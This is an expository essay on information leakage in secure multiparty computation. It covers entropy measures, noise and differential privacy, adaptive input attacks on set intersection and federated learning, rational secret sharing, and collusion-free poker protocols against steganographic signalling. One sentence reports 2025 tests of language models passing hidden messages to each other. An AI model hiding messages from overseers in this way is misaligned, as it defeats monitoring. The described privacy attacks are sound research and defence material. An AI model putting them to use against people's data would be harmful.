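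Min-entropy only partly solves the problem because it still averages over results. The 31% combines the certainty after a sum of 12 with the one-in-six chance after a sum of 7. A participant who wants protection in every case has to check the worst result separately, and with two dice that result leaves no protection. For ordinary salary averages, the choice of measure matters less. Baccarini and colleagues compared min-entropy and ordinary entropy for Poisson inputs and found that the losses became more similar as the inputs became more varied. They preferred ordinary entropy because it gave them exact formulas, which min-entropy does not.

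### Announcing an approximate result

If a result reveals too much, the participants can agree to compute a slightly different one. Ah-Fat and Huth call this *function substitution*. In the simplest version, the protocol adds a random number, which no participant sees, to the result and announces only the sum. The participants decide in advance how large an error they will tolerate.

Ah-Fat and Huth prove that adding noise to the result never helps the attacker, and that the entropy it preserves cannot exceed the entropy of the noise. Noise of −1, 0 or +1 can therefore preserve at most log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of the target's entropy, and it may preserve much less. If the dice protocol adds one of these three numbers at random, the target keeps 2.099 bits instead of 1.896, but the announced total is wrong two times out of three.

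The attacker's chance of guessing the roll remains 11 in 36, however the protocol weights the three numbers. If the other two dice appear to add up to 4, for instance, the attacker can guess that the target rolled a 2. Whatever the noise was, some roll of the spectator's die fits this guess, so the noise doesn't make the guess any worse.

Noise works better when the organisers fit it to the function and to what they want to hide. In one of Ah-Fat and Huth's examples, the attacker's input turns the function into 15 times the target's number minus 23 times the spectator's. Both numbers lie between 1 and 30, with higher ones more likely, and the attacker wants to know only whether the target's number is odd or even. Without noise, it would guess correctly about 98% of the time. Adding −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability lowers that to 68% (0.56 bits of min-entropy). Ah-Fat and Huth's optimisation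 method gives the three values probabilities of 30%, 49% and 21% instead, which lowers it to 59% (0.77 bits).

This is because lowering the target's number by 3 and the spectator's by 2 raises the result by 1, so neighbouring results usually suggest opposite answers about whether the target's number is odd or even. Noise that shifts the result about half the time makes odd and even nearly equally likely. Evenly spread noise hides the answer less well because it shifts the result two times out of three, so the attacker can assume a shift and usually be right. The more protective noise makes the result wrong by 1 in about half of all runs, in a function whose values range from −675 to 427.

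This solution is designed for one attacker, one target and one question, and noise that hides whether a number is odd does little to hide its size. The method also assumes that everyone's beliefs about the others' inputs are public. The calculations can be slow. In the general case, the time grows with the square of the product of the input ranges, so two inputs with a thousand possible values each could require on the order of a trillion steps. Galois' *Measuring the Privacy of Computations* describes luigi-qif, a tool that can do some of this work. It takes an unmodified MPC program and the bounds of the private inputs, and estimates how much someone who sees only the output can infer about those inputs.

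### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's input can change the probabilities of the possible results. Let *D* and *D*′ be two lists of inputs that differ in one person's entry. A randomised computation *M* is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *Z* of results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *Z*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *Z*].

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, changing one person's input can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely as before. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The limit applies to every person, whether boss or staff, and to every possible result, not just on average.

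For a sum, the standard method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away on both sides. The average size of the noise is the range of a single input divided by ε. If salaries can lie between $0 and $200,000 and ε is 1, the announced total is off by $200,000 on average. For 1,000 people, this changes the average salary by $200, which hardly matters. With 25 people the error is $8,000, and with six it is more than $33,000. If a boss earns a million, either that salary is counted as $200,000, which distorts the average, or the range has to be five times as large, which makes the noise five times as large too. By comparison, Baccarini and colleagues would let 25 honest contributors publish their exact average, which reduces the entropy of each person's salary by 1%, but only if the salaries are similar.

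The Laplace noise has to come from inside the secure computation, as with function substitution, because anyone who knew it could subtract it.

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can infer from a single result, including the result of a one-off computation such as an auction or electronic vote. Ah-Fat and Huth argue that it is a poor fit for such computations because it guards against an attacker who puts the same query to two databases that differ in one entry, which nobody can do in an auction. This objection is weak because the definition compares two lists of inputs, but only one of them has to exist. Repeated queries are also more realistic than they suggest. If one person leaves a survey between two runs, the runs use lists that differ in one entry.

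They also object that differential privacy does not model what attackers believe, but its guarantee holds whatever those beliefs are, which is useful when nobody knows them. They stress that their own model lets attackers collude. Differential privacy covers collusion too, because its guarantee still holds against a coalition that knows every input except the target's, as long as the coalition doesn't know the noise.

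The better objection is that differential privacy makes the result less accurate. Ah-Fat and Huth (2019) point out that with two parties, a differentially private result could hardly change when one party's input, which is half the data, changes. An auction shows how much accuracy is lost. Say that Ana bids 100 and Ben bids either 90 or 110. With ε = 1, Ben's chance of winning can be at most 2.72 times as high with the higher bid as with the lower one. No auction within this limit can pick the right winner more than about 73% of the time in both cases. At that rate, Ben wins 73% of the time with the higher bid and 27% with the lower one, and 73 is already about 2.72 times 27. Few bidders would accept an auction that picks the wrong winner more than a quarter of the time.

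Ah-Fat and Huth are right about small auctions, but their own remedy has the same problem. They admit that a vote could hardly tolerate any deviation from the true count, and a bidder who loses to a lower bid will be just as unhappy whether the cause is a virtual input or Laplace noise.

Unlike Laplace noise, function substitution lets the participants set a strict limit on the error. But with a strict limit, some results can reveal the other participants' inputs exactly. In the dice game with noise of at most 1, the other two dice can appear to add up to 13, and the attacker then knows that both are sixes. Differential privacy does not allow such a result, so noise limited to 1 can never satisfy it.

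## Inputs chosen to learn more than an honest agent would

An attacker can learn more from many functions by entering a false input, because they reveal more for some inputs than for others, although a false salary gains it nothing in a salary average. No protocol can make an agent enter its true input. An agent that earns $50,000 but enters $90,000 behaves exactly like an honest agent that earns $90,000, and even a trusted party would see only the number it received. Ah-Fat and Huth criticise the standard notions of security for ignoring how much an attacker can influence the leakage by choosing its input before the protocol starts.

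Halpern and Teague (2004) point out in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* that some inputs cannot be false. In an election, a vote is whatever the voter says it is. But if a senator asks colleagues how they intend to vote on a bill, their answers may differ from the votes they later cast. When the inputs are salaries, calendars or lists of patients, the protocol likewise receives only claims, which may be false.

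### Is your number larger than mine?

Suppose Ben holds a secret number from 1 to 16, each equally likely, and Ana can use a secure protocol to ask whether it is larger than hers. If she enters 8, a yes leaves the numbers 9 to 16 and a no leaves 1 to 8. Either way, eight candidates remain, and the entropy of Ben's number falls from 4 bits to 3. If she enters 1, the answer is yes fifteen times out of sixteen, and a yes rules out only the number 1. A no would give her Ben's number at once, but it is rare. On average she learns

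−(1/16) log₂(1/16) − (15/16) log₂(15/16) ≈ 0.34 bits.

If Ana is honest and her number is equally likely to be any of the sixteen, she learns about 0.72 bits on average. If she enters 8 every time, she learns 1 bit, which is a modest gain, but she may not learn the answer to her real question. For example, if her true number is 3 and she enters 8 and gets a no, she still doesn't know whether Ben's number is larger than 3.

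She gains much more if Ben agrees to several runs. Say his number is 11. Ana enters 8 and gets a yes, then 12 and gets a no, which leaves 9 to 12. She enters 10 and gets a yes, then 11 and gets a no, so the number is 11. Four runs are enough to find any number from 1 to 16, and twenty are enough for any number up to a million. An honest Ana would have entered the same number and received the same answer four times. If they had been computing a sum, extra runs wouldn't have helped her, whatever she entered, as long as the others' inputs stayed the same.

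### Counting the names on two lists

Two organisations may want to know how many people appear on both their lists, for example how many of the people who saw an advertisement later bought the product. Protocols for *private set intersection* find the names that two lists share, and some reveal only the number of shared names.

Even the count can identify people if an attacker chooses its lists well. Suppose it wants to use five runs to find out which of eight people are on a clinic's list of infected patients. It enters all eight, and the count is 2. It enters persons 1 to 4, and the count is 2 again, so none of persons 5 to 8 is a patient. Persons 1 and 2 give a count of 1, so one of persons 3 and 4 is also a patient. Person 1 alone gives 0, so person 2 is a patient. Person 3 alone gives 1, so person 3 is a patient and person 4 is not.

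*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested an attack of this kind and a stronger one that uses what the attacker already knows about people. One of its three scenarios was COVID-19 contact tracing, in which phones exchange random tokens. *Birds of a Feather Leak Together*, a summary of the work, describes an attacker who places phones to collect tokens, observes people's symptoms, and puts people with fever and cough in the same group. Each group is then more likely to be entirely infected or entirely uninfected, in which case a single count reveals the status of everyone in it.

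In 135 runs, the stronger attack found the tokens of 25.9 infected patients on average, or about one for every five runs. This was 1.5 times as many as the simpler attack found. Across the three scenarios, the average number of members of the other party's list that the two attacks identified ranged from 2.0 to 72.7. Guo and colleagues warn that revealing even one person's membership may violate privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR.

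Attackers need fewer runs when the result is more detailed. *Private set union* gives two parties their combined list but hides which names both of them had. A party that enters an empty list gets the other's whole list back. A minimum list length prevents this, but *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get round it. An attacker with 200 names enters the first hundred. Any of the other hundred that appear in the result must have come from the other party. The attacker then enters the second hundred and checks for names from the first. After two runs, it knows which of its 200 names the other party holds. Raguso and colleagues ran this attack against lists of up to a million entries in 0.74 to 3.13 seconds.

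Some protocols reveal only the length of the combined list. Three extra runs are enough to adapt any attack on overlap counts to these protocols. Suppose the attacker enters two lists of three names, with no names in common, and gets totals of 11 and 12, then enters all six names and gets 13. The other party's list must have 11 + 12 − 13 = 10 entries. The attacker can then turn every total into an overlap count by adding the length of the list it entered to the length of the other party's list and subtracting the total.

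Raguso and colleagues also attacked a protocol from Meta that links records about the same person in two databases, using several identifiers such as names and email addresses. To run faster, the protocol reveals some of the structure of the records in addition to the matches. Three of the attacks use this structure to reconstruct part of the other party's records from a single run.

### A server that chooses other people's inputs

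An attacker can learn a great deal from a sum by changing other parties' inputs, although it learns nothing extra by changing its own. This is possible in *federated learning*, in which many users train one model together without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each user uses its own data to compute an update to the model's parameters, and the server adds up these updates to improve the model. A server with access to a single user's update can often reconstruct much of the data behind it. Designers therefore added *secure aggregation*, a form of MPC that reveals only the sum to the server.

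Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, found that a dishonest server could get round secure aggregation by sending different models to different users. The target receives the real model, while everyone else receives a version that always produces an update of zero, so the sum of all the updates is exactly the target's update. The attack works equally well regardless of the number of users.

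The server can force a zero update because many neural networks consist of units that output zero whenever their input is zero or negative. It sets the parameters so that this happens for any data. Small changes to the parameters then don't affect the model's output, so training leaves them unchanged. In some systems, users send back their retrained model instead of an update. Users who received the false model then return it unchanged, and the server subtracts those known copies from the sum.

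The attack would succeed even if a trusted party added up the updates. Proofs for secure aggregation assume that the attacker has no control over honest users' inputs, but here those inputs depend on the model the server sends.

The target sees nothing unusual, but the other users could notice that their updates are zero. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a less conspicuous attack that reveals one fact about the target, such as whether a particular photograph is in its data. The server alters only two parameters, less than a thousandth of a percent of the tested model. It trains the target's copy so that these parameters receive a non-zero update only if the photograph is present, and ensures that they receive no update in the other copies. In tests on three collections of images, the attack was correct about 99% of the time when users trained on up to 128 images at once, and more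 than 96% of the time in the worst setup.

Users can defend themselves in several ways:

- **Refusing to send a zero update.** If all the users with the false model drop out, too few remain for the server to unmask the sum. This doesn't stop the attack on two parameters, because honest updates also contain many zeros.
- **Comparing models.** Users sign a fingerprint of the model they received and exchange it through the server, and they stop if the fingerprints differ. The exchange can take an extra round, which is a nuisance when the users are phones that may go offline.
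- **Tying the masks to the model.** In secure aggregation, each pair of users shares a secret mask that one adds and the other subtracts, so that it cancels in the sum. If they compute the mask from both their secret and the model, it cancels only when they received the same model. Otherwise the server gets a meaningless number. This takes no extra round.
- **Adding noise.** Each user can blur its own update, at some cost to the model's accuracy. But the server still knows whose update it has isolated. Noise that the server is supposed to add gives no protection, since a dishonest server can leave it out.

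I think the third defence is best because it removes the cause of the attack and adds almost no overhead. But like the comparison of models, it works only if users can verify one another's keys. Neither defence stops a server from sending the same malicious model to everyone, which can reveal that somebody has the photograph, though not who. Some systems also deliberately let users work on different versions of the model, and Pasquini and colleagues left that case open. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists the attack as a threat and recommends checking that all users received the same model.

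### Agents that want to be the only ones who know

An agent may also lie about its input to keep the others from learning the result. If five agents are summing 4, 7, 1, 9 and 5, agent 5 can enter 11 instead of 5, which makes the total 32. It then subtracts the extra 6, so only it knows the true total of 26. If two agents do this, no one learns the true total, because each can correct only for its own lie.

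Shoham and Tennenholtz studied such agents in *Non-Cooperative Computing*. Each agent wants above all to learn the true result, and secondly wants the others not to learn it. The agents report to a trusted party, but they may lie or decline to take part. A function is *non-cooperatively computable* if telling the truth is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by lying when the others are honest.

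It is easy to work out which functions qualify when each agent holds one bit, any combination of bits is possible, and the result is yes or no. An agent can lie safely only if it can always work out the true result from the one its lie produces. A lie that also misleads the others meets this condition in two cases. Either changing the agent's bit always reverses the result, so the agent can reverse it back, or the agent's true bit already settles the result, so the agent doesn't need the protocol.

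| Question | Agents that can lie and still know the answer |
|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | All |
| Does anyone hold a 1? | Those with a 1 |
| Does everyone hold a 1? | Those with a 0 |
| Do at least two of three agents hold a 1? | None |

In the majority question, suppose an agent holds a 1 and enters 0. If the protocol answers no, the other two agents may both hold 0, making the true answer no, or one of them may hold 1, making it yes. The agent cannot tell which is the case, and the others may have received a wrong answer. Majority votes are therefore immune to this kind of false input, provided that agents care more about knowing the answer than about keeping it from others.

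When agents compute a sum, lying doesn't help an agent learn more about the others' numbers, but any agent can lie so that only it knows the true total. When Ana and Ben compare numbers from 1 to 16, a well-chosen false number reveals more about Ben's number, but Ana usually risks not learning the true answer if she lies. Agents at the end of the range are exceptions. If Ana holds 16, she knows in advance that Ben's number isn't larger. Before choosing a function, a designer needs to know whether to expect agents that lie to learn more about others or agents that lie to keep the result to themselves.

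### Agents that keep back their shares

Agents with no reason to lie about their inputs may still have a reason not to help the others at the end. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates this with heirs to a hidden pot of gold. The deceased has divided the gold's location into shares, and the heirs must combine enough shares to find it. Each heir wants the location and would prefer that few others get it.

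Suppose there are three heirs, finding the gold requires all three shares, and everyone is supposed to announce their share at the same moment. If the other two announce theirs, an heir who keeps quiet is the only one who learns the location. If either of the others keeps quiet, the heir can't find the gold whatever the heir does. Keeping quiet is never worse and sometimes better, so three rational heirs all keep quiet and nobody finds the gold.

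More rounds don't help if everyone knows which one is the last. Nobody has a reason to send anything useful in the last round, because nobody can reward it afterwards. The same is then true of the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a known maximum length works for such agents, whether they want to reconstruct a secret or compute any function whose result can vary. Their result covered all the standard MPC protocols of the time.

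The proof depends on a strict definition of rational play, which repeatedly eliminates every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Halpern and Teague note that their result does not hold under some other standard definitions of equilibrium.

Their solution makes the end unpredictable. In every attempt, each of the three agents tosses a biased coin that shows 1 with probability α. They exchange masked bits, which tell everyone whether the number of 1s is odd but not what the others tossed. If it is odd, every agent with a 1 sends its share to the others. If all three have a 1, everyone learns the secret. If only one does, a single share becomes public and nobody learns anything about the secret. If no agent has broken the rules and the secret is still unknown, the issuer hands out new shares, which can't be combined with the old ones, and the agents try again.

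Now suppose an agent has tossed a 1 and the number of 1s is odd. It can keep back its share and hope that the other two also have 1s, in which case it alone learns the secret. The probability of this is

*P* = α² / (α² + (1 − α)²).

Otherwise both others have 0s. They expected one share and see none, so they know that someone cheated and stop for good, and the cheat never learns the secret. Suppose that learning the secret together with the others is worth 1 to an agent, learning it alone 5, and not learning it 0. An agent gains from cheating only if *P* is above 1/5, so α has to be below 1/3 to deter it. The protocol takes 5/α³ rounds on average, which is then more than 135. If learning the secret alone is worth 50, α has to be below 1/8, and the average is more than 2,560 rounds. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) points out that the number of rounds has no fixed upper limit.

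Three or more agents can use the same method to reveal the result of an MPC protocol if the function is non-cooperatively computable. The designer has to know roughly how much the agents value exclusive knowledge, or α may be too high. Messages also have to arrive on time and simultaneously. No version of the method works for two agents who each hold one of two necessary shares, however long it runs.

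The method also assumes that agents cheat alone. If two of the three pool their coins and both have a 1, they know from the odd total that the third also has a 1 and is about to send its share. They can then withhold their own shares and learn the secret without risk, despite the random ending.

### Limits, commitments, audits and penalties

**Limits on repeated runs** work best when each run reveals little. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so after three comparisons Ben's number has at least one bit of entropy left on average. But a limit of one run doesn't stop an attacker from entering an empty list in a set union, or prevent the single-run attacks on Meta's protocol. According to *Birds of a Feather Leak Together*, an attacker restricted to one contact-tracing query a day could identify four to eight members in 30 days. An attacker with several identities or several partners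 also gets a separate allowance of runs for each. Differential privacy can cap what each run reveals, whatever the attacker enters, but the total that can leak grows with each run.

Changes to the private data between runs offer some protection, because most attacks that build on earlier answers rely on the other party's list staying the same.

**Input commitments** stop an agent from adapting its input between runs. The agent locks in an encrypted input before the first run and proves each time that it is using the same one. If Ana has committed to 8, she gets the same answer in all four runs and learns only 1 bit. The attacker with eight names learns that two of them are patients, but not which two. However, an agent can still commit to a false input, and some inputs have to change. A shop that gains customers every day must be able to replace its list, and a dishonest shop could use each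 replacement to learn something new.

An audit can check an input if someone else knows the true value. An employer could sign a salary figure, and the employee's agent could prove that its hidden input carries a valid signature without revealing the figure. The group then has to trust the employer. This method doesn't work for the highest price a buyer would pay, because only the buyer knows it.

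Penalties can make up for rare audits. If a lie is worth $1,000 and an audit exposes one lie in twenty, the fine has to exceed $20,000, and someone has to be able to collect it. Protocols for covert agents don't catch such lies, because they detect wrong messages and a false input produces none. Sometimes the result itself makes lying risky. A farmer who entered a high bid in the sugar-beet auction just to influence the price could have ended up buying production rights he didn't want. An attacker who enters a made-up list in a set-intersection protocol faces no comparable risk.

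## Secret messages hidden inside a correct protocol

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla play five-card poker over a network, with a secure protocol in place of a dealer. The protocol shuffles the cards and deals them so that each player sees only their own hand. Ben and Carla have agreed to cheat. If they can tell each other their cards, each of them knows ten of the 52 cards instead of five, and whichever of them has the weaker hand can fold before betting more money.

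The standard definition of security doesn't protect Ana from this. It treats a coalition as a single attacker, so it allows Ben and Carla to know each other's hands. That is reasonable if they can phone each other. But if they sit in separate rooms without phones, the protocol may be their only way to communicate during the game, and a protocol can meet the definition and still let them do so.

In 1985, Claude Crépeau found ways to limit what a coalition can do in poker without a dealer, and asked whether a protocol could remove that power entirely. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) gave the first general answer, showing that this is possible for poker but not for every game.

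### How to hide a queen in a random number

Suppose the protocol requires Ben to publish a random number from 0 to 1,299,999. Before the game, he and Carla picked a secret number from 0 to 12 at random and got 9. Ben's highest card is a queen, which they count as 12. He adds 9 to get 21, then divides by 13 and keeps the remainder, 8. He randomly picks a number that leaves the same remainder, 686,629, and publishes it. Carla divides it by 13, finds the remainder 8 and subtracts 9. She gets −1, which is 12 modulo 13, so she knows that Ben has a queen.

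Ana sees a random number, as the protocol requires. Ben and Carla chose the 9 at random, so all thirteen remainders were equally likely whatever Ben held, and no test can tell his number from an honest player's. Ben and Carla can prepare a list of secret numbers and use a new one for every signal.

Hiding a message inside another that looks innocent is called *steganography*. In tests published in 2025, the language models of the time needed extra help to reliably pass each other hidden messages in ordinary text without being noticed.

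Honest players would like to stop the game as soon as anyone communicates in a way the protocol doesn't provide for. Lepinski and colleagues point to two known results that seem to make this hopeless. Nobody can detect steganography in messages that contain more than a minimum of randomness, and secure protocols need a lot of randomness. Even simple encryption does, because without it the queen of hearts would always encrypt to the same ciphertext, and anyone with the public key could recognise it by encrypting all 52 cards and comparing.

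The others cannot detect a hidden signal from Ben, but they can prevent one by accepting only one possible message from him at any given moment. He then has no choice of message in which to hide a signal.

### Players who can reach only the dealer

The new definition again compares the protocol with a trusted party, here an honest dealer. This time each player sits in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, and can communicate only with the dealer. A protocol is *collusion-free* if it lets cheating players achieve only what they could achieve from their cages.

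Each cheater has a separate simulator, rather than one for the whole coalition, and the simulators cannot communicate during the game. If Ben tells Carla about his queen in the real protocol and she bets based on that information, her simulator cannot imitate her because it has access only to her own cards.

One complication is that all the real players see the same public messages, bit for bit, while isolated simulators have no way to invent identical ones. The definition therefore allows an efficient function *f* to combine the simulators' outputs after the game. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are Ben's and Carla's real views, and *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the outputs of their two simulators, the requirement is roughly

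*f*(*o*₁, *o*₂) ≈ (*V*₁, *V*₂).

The full definition also requires the cards and moves of the real game to match those of the ideal game. It allows any number of players to cheat as long as one is honest, so it can't guarantee that the game will finish.

It also leaves Ben and Carla some room to cooperate. They can plan a strategy beforehand and compare notes afterwards, for instance to work out how Ana plays. During the game they can still signal through moves the rules allow, because an honest dealer would pass those on too.

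The protocol also doesn't stop the players from winking, coughing or sending a message at a carefully chosen moment. A link between agents that the protocol does not provide, such as a phone line, is an *outside channel*. Lepinski and colleagues call these links "side channels", a term that more often refers to things like the duration of a run. They argue that a designer must ensure that the protocol itself doesn't help cheats, so that they need some external means. I think that is the right division of labour, but it means that someone else has to keep the players apart. A collusion-free protocol is hardly better than an ordinary one for three people playing at home with phones.

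### Leaving each player one acceptable message

In theory, a simple solution is for each player to commit to a complete strategy before the game, and for an ordinary secure computation to play the strategies against each other. But a complete strategy for poker would take more symbols to write down than there are elementary particles in the universe, and people wouldn't enjoy playing this way. Lepinski and colleagues wanted players to be able to choose their moves during the game.

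Their protocol begins with a preparation phase, in which the players create keys and fix all the random numbers they will need later. Each player puts their random numbers into a *commitment*, an encoding that the others can't read and the player can't change. This phase involves so much randomness that Ben and Carla can hide as many messages in it as they like. But nobody has dealt any cards yet, so they can only tell each other things they could have said before the game.

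The players then deal the cards and play, and from this point on they send every message to everyone. Each player's program takes all its random numbers from the preparation phase, so once Ben has chosen a move, his program can send only one message that the others will accept. If it sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

The others must be able to check that Ben's message is the right one without seeing his random numbers. A zero-knowledge proof would normally allow this, but ordinary ones are themselves random, so Ben could hide his queen in the proof. Lepinski and colleagues instead use *unique* zero-knowledge proofs, which Ben makes with a secret key and the others check with a matching public key. If only one secret value can make a statement true, exactly one proof of the statement passes the check.

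A proof hides Ben's secrets only from people who don't know his secret key. If Carla knows it, she can read the secret behind a proof that looks correct to Ana. So Ben must be the only one who knows his key, even though he would gladly share it. He can't be allowed to choose it, because he could tell Carla his choice before the game. The players can't generate it for him over a public channel either, because they would have to encrypt what they send him, and he could have given Carla his decryption key in advance.

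This is why the protocol needs sealed envelopes. At the end of the preparation phase, each player writes a secret contribution for every other player, seals it in an envelope and puts it on the table. Nobody may open an envelope until they have put down all their own, and the others stop the game if anyone opens one early. Ben's key depends on what Ana wrote to him, which Carla cannot know. Ben can't pass it on in his envelope to Carla, because he had to seal that envelope before he could open Ana's.

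The only remaining channel for secret messages is the game itself. Ben could encode his key in his bets and discards for Carla to read. But a game with a fixed number of moves can carry only a limited number of bits. If poker let him send 200, for example, the players would use keys so long that 200 bits of information about one would be useless.

Unique proofs are difficult to construct correctly. In *Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection*, Quach, Tyner and Wichs (2025) found and fixed a subtle circularity in earlier work. They also built unique proofs from a different mathematical assumption, which had been an open problem. The poker protocol needs only a weaker form that works for a limited number of statements, and Lepinski and colleagues announced a separate construction for it.

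### Which games can be protected

Lepinski and colleagues prove that a collusion-free protocol always exists under certain conditions. In three further theorems, they show that such a protocol may not exist if one of the conditions is missing. A game is finite if it has a fixed number of players and stages, and a move is public if everyone immediately learns what it was.

| Theorem | Type of game | Channels | Is there a collusion-free protocol? |
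|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finite, all moves public | Broadcast and envelopes | Always, if trapdoor permutations exist |
| 2 | Finite, all moves public | Broadcast only | Not for every game |
| 3 | No fixed end, all moves public | Broadcast and envelopes | Not for every game |
| 4 | Finite, some moves private | Broadcast and envelopes | Not for every game |

The negative results all use variations on a small guessing game. A dealer privately shows Ben three cards, each red or black with equal probability. Ben publicly guesses the colour of the first card, then Carla guesses the second and Ana the third. Then the dealer announces who was right.

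Ben can always guess correctly from his cage. But then Carla learns from his guess only the colour of the first card, which has nothing to do with hers, so she is right half the time. He could use his guess to tell her the colour of the second card instead, but then he would often be wrong. Whatever they plan, they cannot both be right in more than half of all games.

If the players have only a broadcast channel, Ben and Carla can both be right every time. Before the game, they agree on all the random choices that Ben's program will make. Carla runs a copy of his program and feeds it every message she hears. Since Ben's program can work out his three cards from those messages, so can her copy. No protocol can prevent this unless Ben receives something that Carla can't hear, which is why the players need envelopes or some other private channel.

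Envelopes stop helping if the game can go on for as long as Ben likes. Suppose his envelopes contained 10,000 bits. In each round, he uses his guess to reveal one bit to Carla, with a code they agreed on beforehand. After 10,000 rounds, she knows everything he knows and can run a copy of his program. From then on, both can guess right in every round. If the protocol provides new envelopes during the game to prevent this, Ben can put a message for Carla in one of them.

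Private moves create a problem because a player's program has to send a message that depends on the move, even if the message is encrypted. Ben can work out in advance which message each possible move would produce, then choose a move whose message has a feature he and Carla have agreed on, such as an even last digit. In the cages, Carla would never have seen such a message.

Lepinski and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of poker. In the ordinary game, everyone sees the positions of the cards a player replaces, for example the first and third. In the variant, Poker′, the others learn only how many cards the player replaced. Both versions have protocols that are secure by the standard definition, but only ordinary poker has a collusion-free one.

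No protocol can protect Poker′, even though it is the version with more secrecy. Suppose Ben replaces two of his five cards. He can choose the two in ten ways, and in either version he can use that choice to send Carla a signal. In ordinary poker, the rules make his choice visible, so the protocol adds nothing to what he could tell her with an honest dealer. In Poker′, an honest dealer would have told Carla only the number of cards he replaced, so the protocol lets him tell her more. The theorem therefore means that cheats in ordinary poker can tell each other no more than the rules already allow, not that they can tell each other less than in Poker′.

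A designer can also turn a private move into a public one. The dealer secretly gives Ben a random code word for each of his options, and Ben announces the code word for his choice, which everybody hears but only the dealer understands. The new game meets the conditions of the first theorem, though the code words give Ben more ways to signal than the original rules did. I expect this tradeoff to be worthwhile for most games, because the alternative is an ordinary secure protocol in which the cheats can say anything.

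### A mediator that scrambles every message

Envelopes are hard to use outside a laboratory because the players have to meet, and someone has to check that the envelopes are unmarked and at the same temperature, and that nobody uses their timing to signal. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) proposed a digital replacement. Its motivating example was the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which auctions radio spectrum and tries to keep bidders from colluding. The FCC could act as a trusted party, but bidders might fear that its employees would leak their bids. An ordinary secure protocol would protect the bids from insiders, but it could undermine the rules against collusion by giving bidders a new way to signal.

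Instead of removing randomness from the players' messages, they add more. Every message passes through a *mediator*, which scrambles it with fresh random numbers before it reaches anyone else. Suppose Ben has to commit to a message *m*. He uses random numbers *r* and sends the mediator *c* = Com(*m*, *r*), along with a proof that he knows what is inside. The mediator picks its own random numbers *r*′ and sends Carla only

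*c*′ = Com(*c*, *r*′),

which is like a locked box inside another locked box. Ben may have chosen *r* so that *c* contains a signal, but Carla can't see *c*. When the time comes to reveal *m*, Ben sends *m* and *r* to the mediator, which passes on *m* and proves to Carla that it was in the inner box. She never learns *r* either. In this basic version, the mediator reads *m* when Ben opens the commitment. A longer version sends *m* in encrypted form, so that only Carla can read it.

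The method works against collusion only if the mediator is honest and the players can communicate only through it. If the mediator is corrupt, Ben and Carla can talk freely through it. Even then, the more elaborate protocols keep the honest players' inputs private and their results correct, as an ordinary secure protocol would, although the mediator can stop the run. These guarantees hold only if the mediator, even when corrupt, sends everyone the same list of public keys during the set-up. Otherwise it could split the players into groups and have each group run a separate computation, which every player would take for the real one.

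This is much better than using a trusted auctioneer. Bidders don't have to trust the FCC with their bids, and they can reasonably rely on it to prevent collusion because it wants to prevent it.

The mediator also prevents a form of collusion that the envelope protocol allows. In that protocol's preparation phase, two players who have never met could use hidden messages to introduce themselves and exchange phone numbers. The definition for mediated protocols rules this out because a cheating player's simulator doesn't know who else is cheating. This matters in a large system that picks its participants at random, where the protocol may be their first contact with each other.

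The 2008 work built only commitments and zero-knowledge proofs between two players. A year later, *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, showed how to compute any function with any number of players. The construction starts from a protocol that is secure in the ordinary sense. When it is Ben's turn to send a message, he and the mediator run a small secure computation that produces the message and reveals it only to the mediator. The mediator then sends every player a fresh commitment to it. Only the mediator sees the actual messages, so Carla has nothing to search for a signal. At the end, each player runs one more computation with the mediator to get their result. Players sign their messages inside these computations so that a corrupt mediator can't change them.

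Quitting can also be a signal. In a protocol with 1,000 rounds, Ben can send Carla about 10 bits by choosing the round in which he drops out, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. The 2008 definition allowed this leak, which its designers thought was unavoidable. The 2009 protocol reduces it to a single bit. If Ben quits, the mediator carries on to the end with dummy commitments, which look the same as real ones. The others learn at the end that somebody quit, but not who or when.

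Some real auctions provide the isolation that a mediator requires. Alwen and colleagues describe an auction among insurance companies held by the Maccabi Health Fund in Israel. The organisers searched the bidders for phones and put each bidder in a separate room. An auctioneer went from room to room, told the bidders the results of the last round and took their next bids. A server using the 2009 protocol could have done his job without learning the bids. Isolation is much harder to guarantee when bidders are in their own offices.

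### When the cheats already have a weak link

The envelope protocol's guarantee covers one game played on its own. The 2009 work proves that designers can also use collusion-free protocols as steps in a larger protocol, provided the steps run one after another. Neither guarantee covers cheats who can exchange a little information another way during the run, perhaps through a different protocol running at the same time.

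*Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) shows that a collusion-free protocol can let parties with a small outside channel share much more than that channel can carry. In its example, the mediator of a collusion-free protocol offers an extra service. Ben can give the mediator a 200-bit message and receive a random 100-bit code, and Carla gets the message if she enters the code. If she is isolated, she has to guess the code, and her chance of success is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the protocol is still collusion-free. But if Ben can send her 100 bits through an outside channel, he can send the code, and she gets all 200 bits of the message. A 100-bit code would also work for a much longer message.

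A protocol is *collusion-preserving* if cheating parties who share an outside channel can communicate no more by running it than they could with the same channel and a trusted party. If the channel carries 100 bits, they can exchange those 100 bits plus whatever the agreed function lets them communicate. In the formal definition, an "environment" supplies everyone's inputs, sees their outputs and may carry messages between the cheating parties during the run. A run of the protocol and a run with the trusted party must look the same to every environment. If the environment carries no messages, this is essentially the older security requirement.

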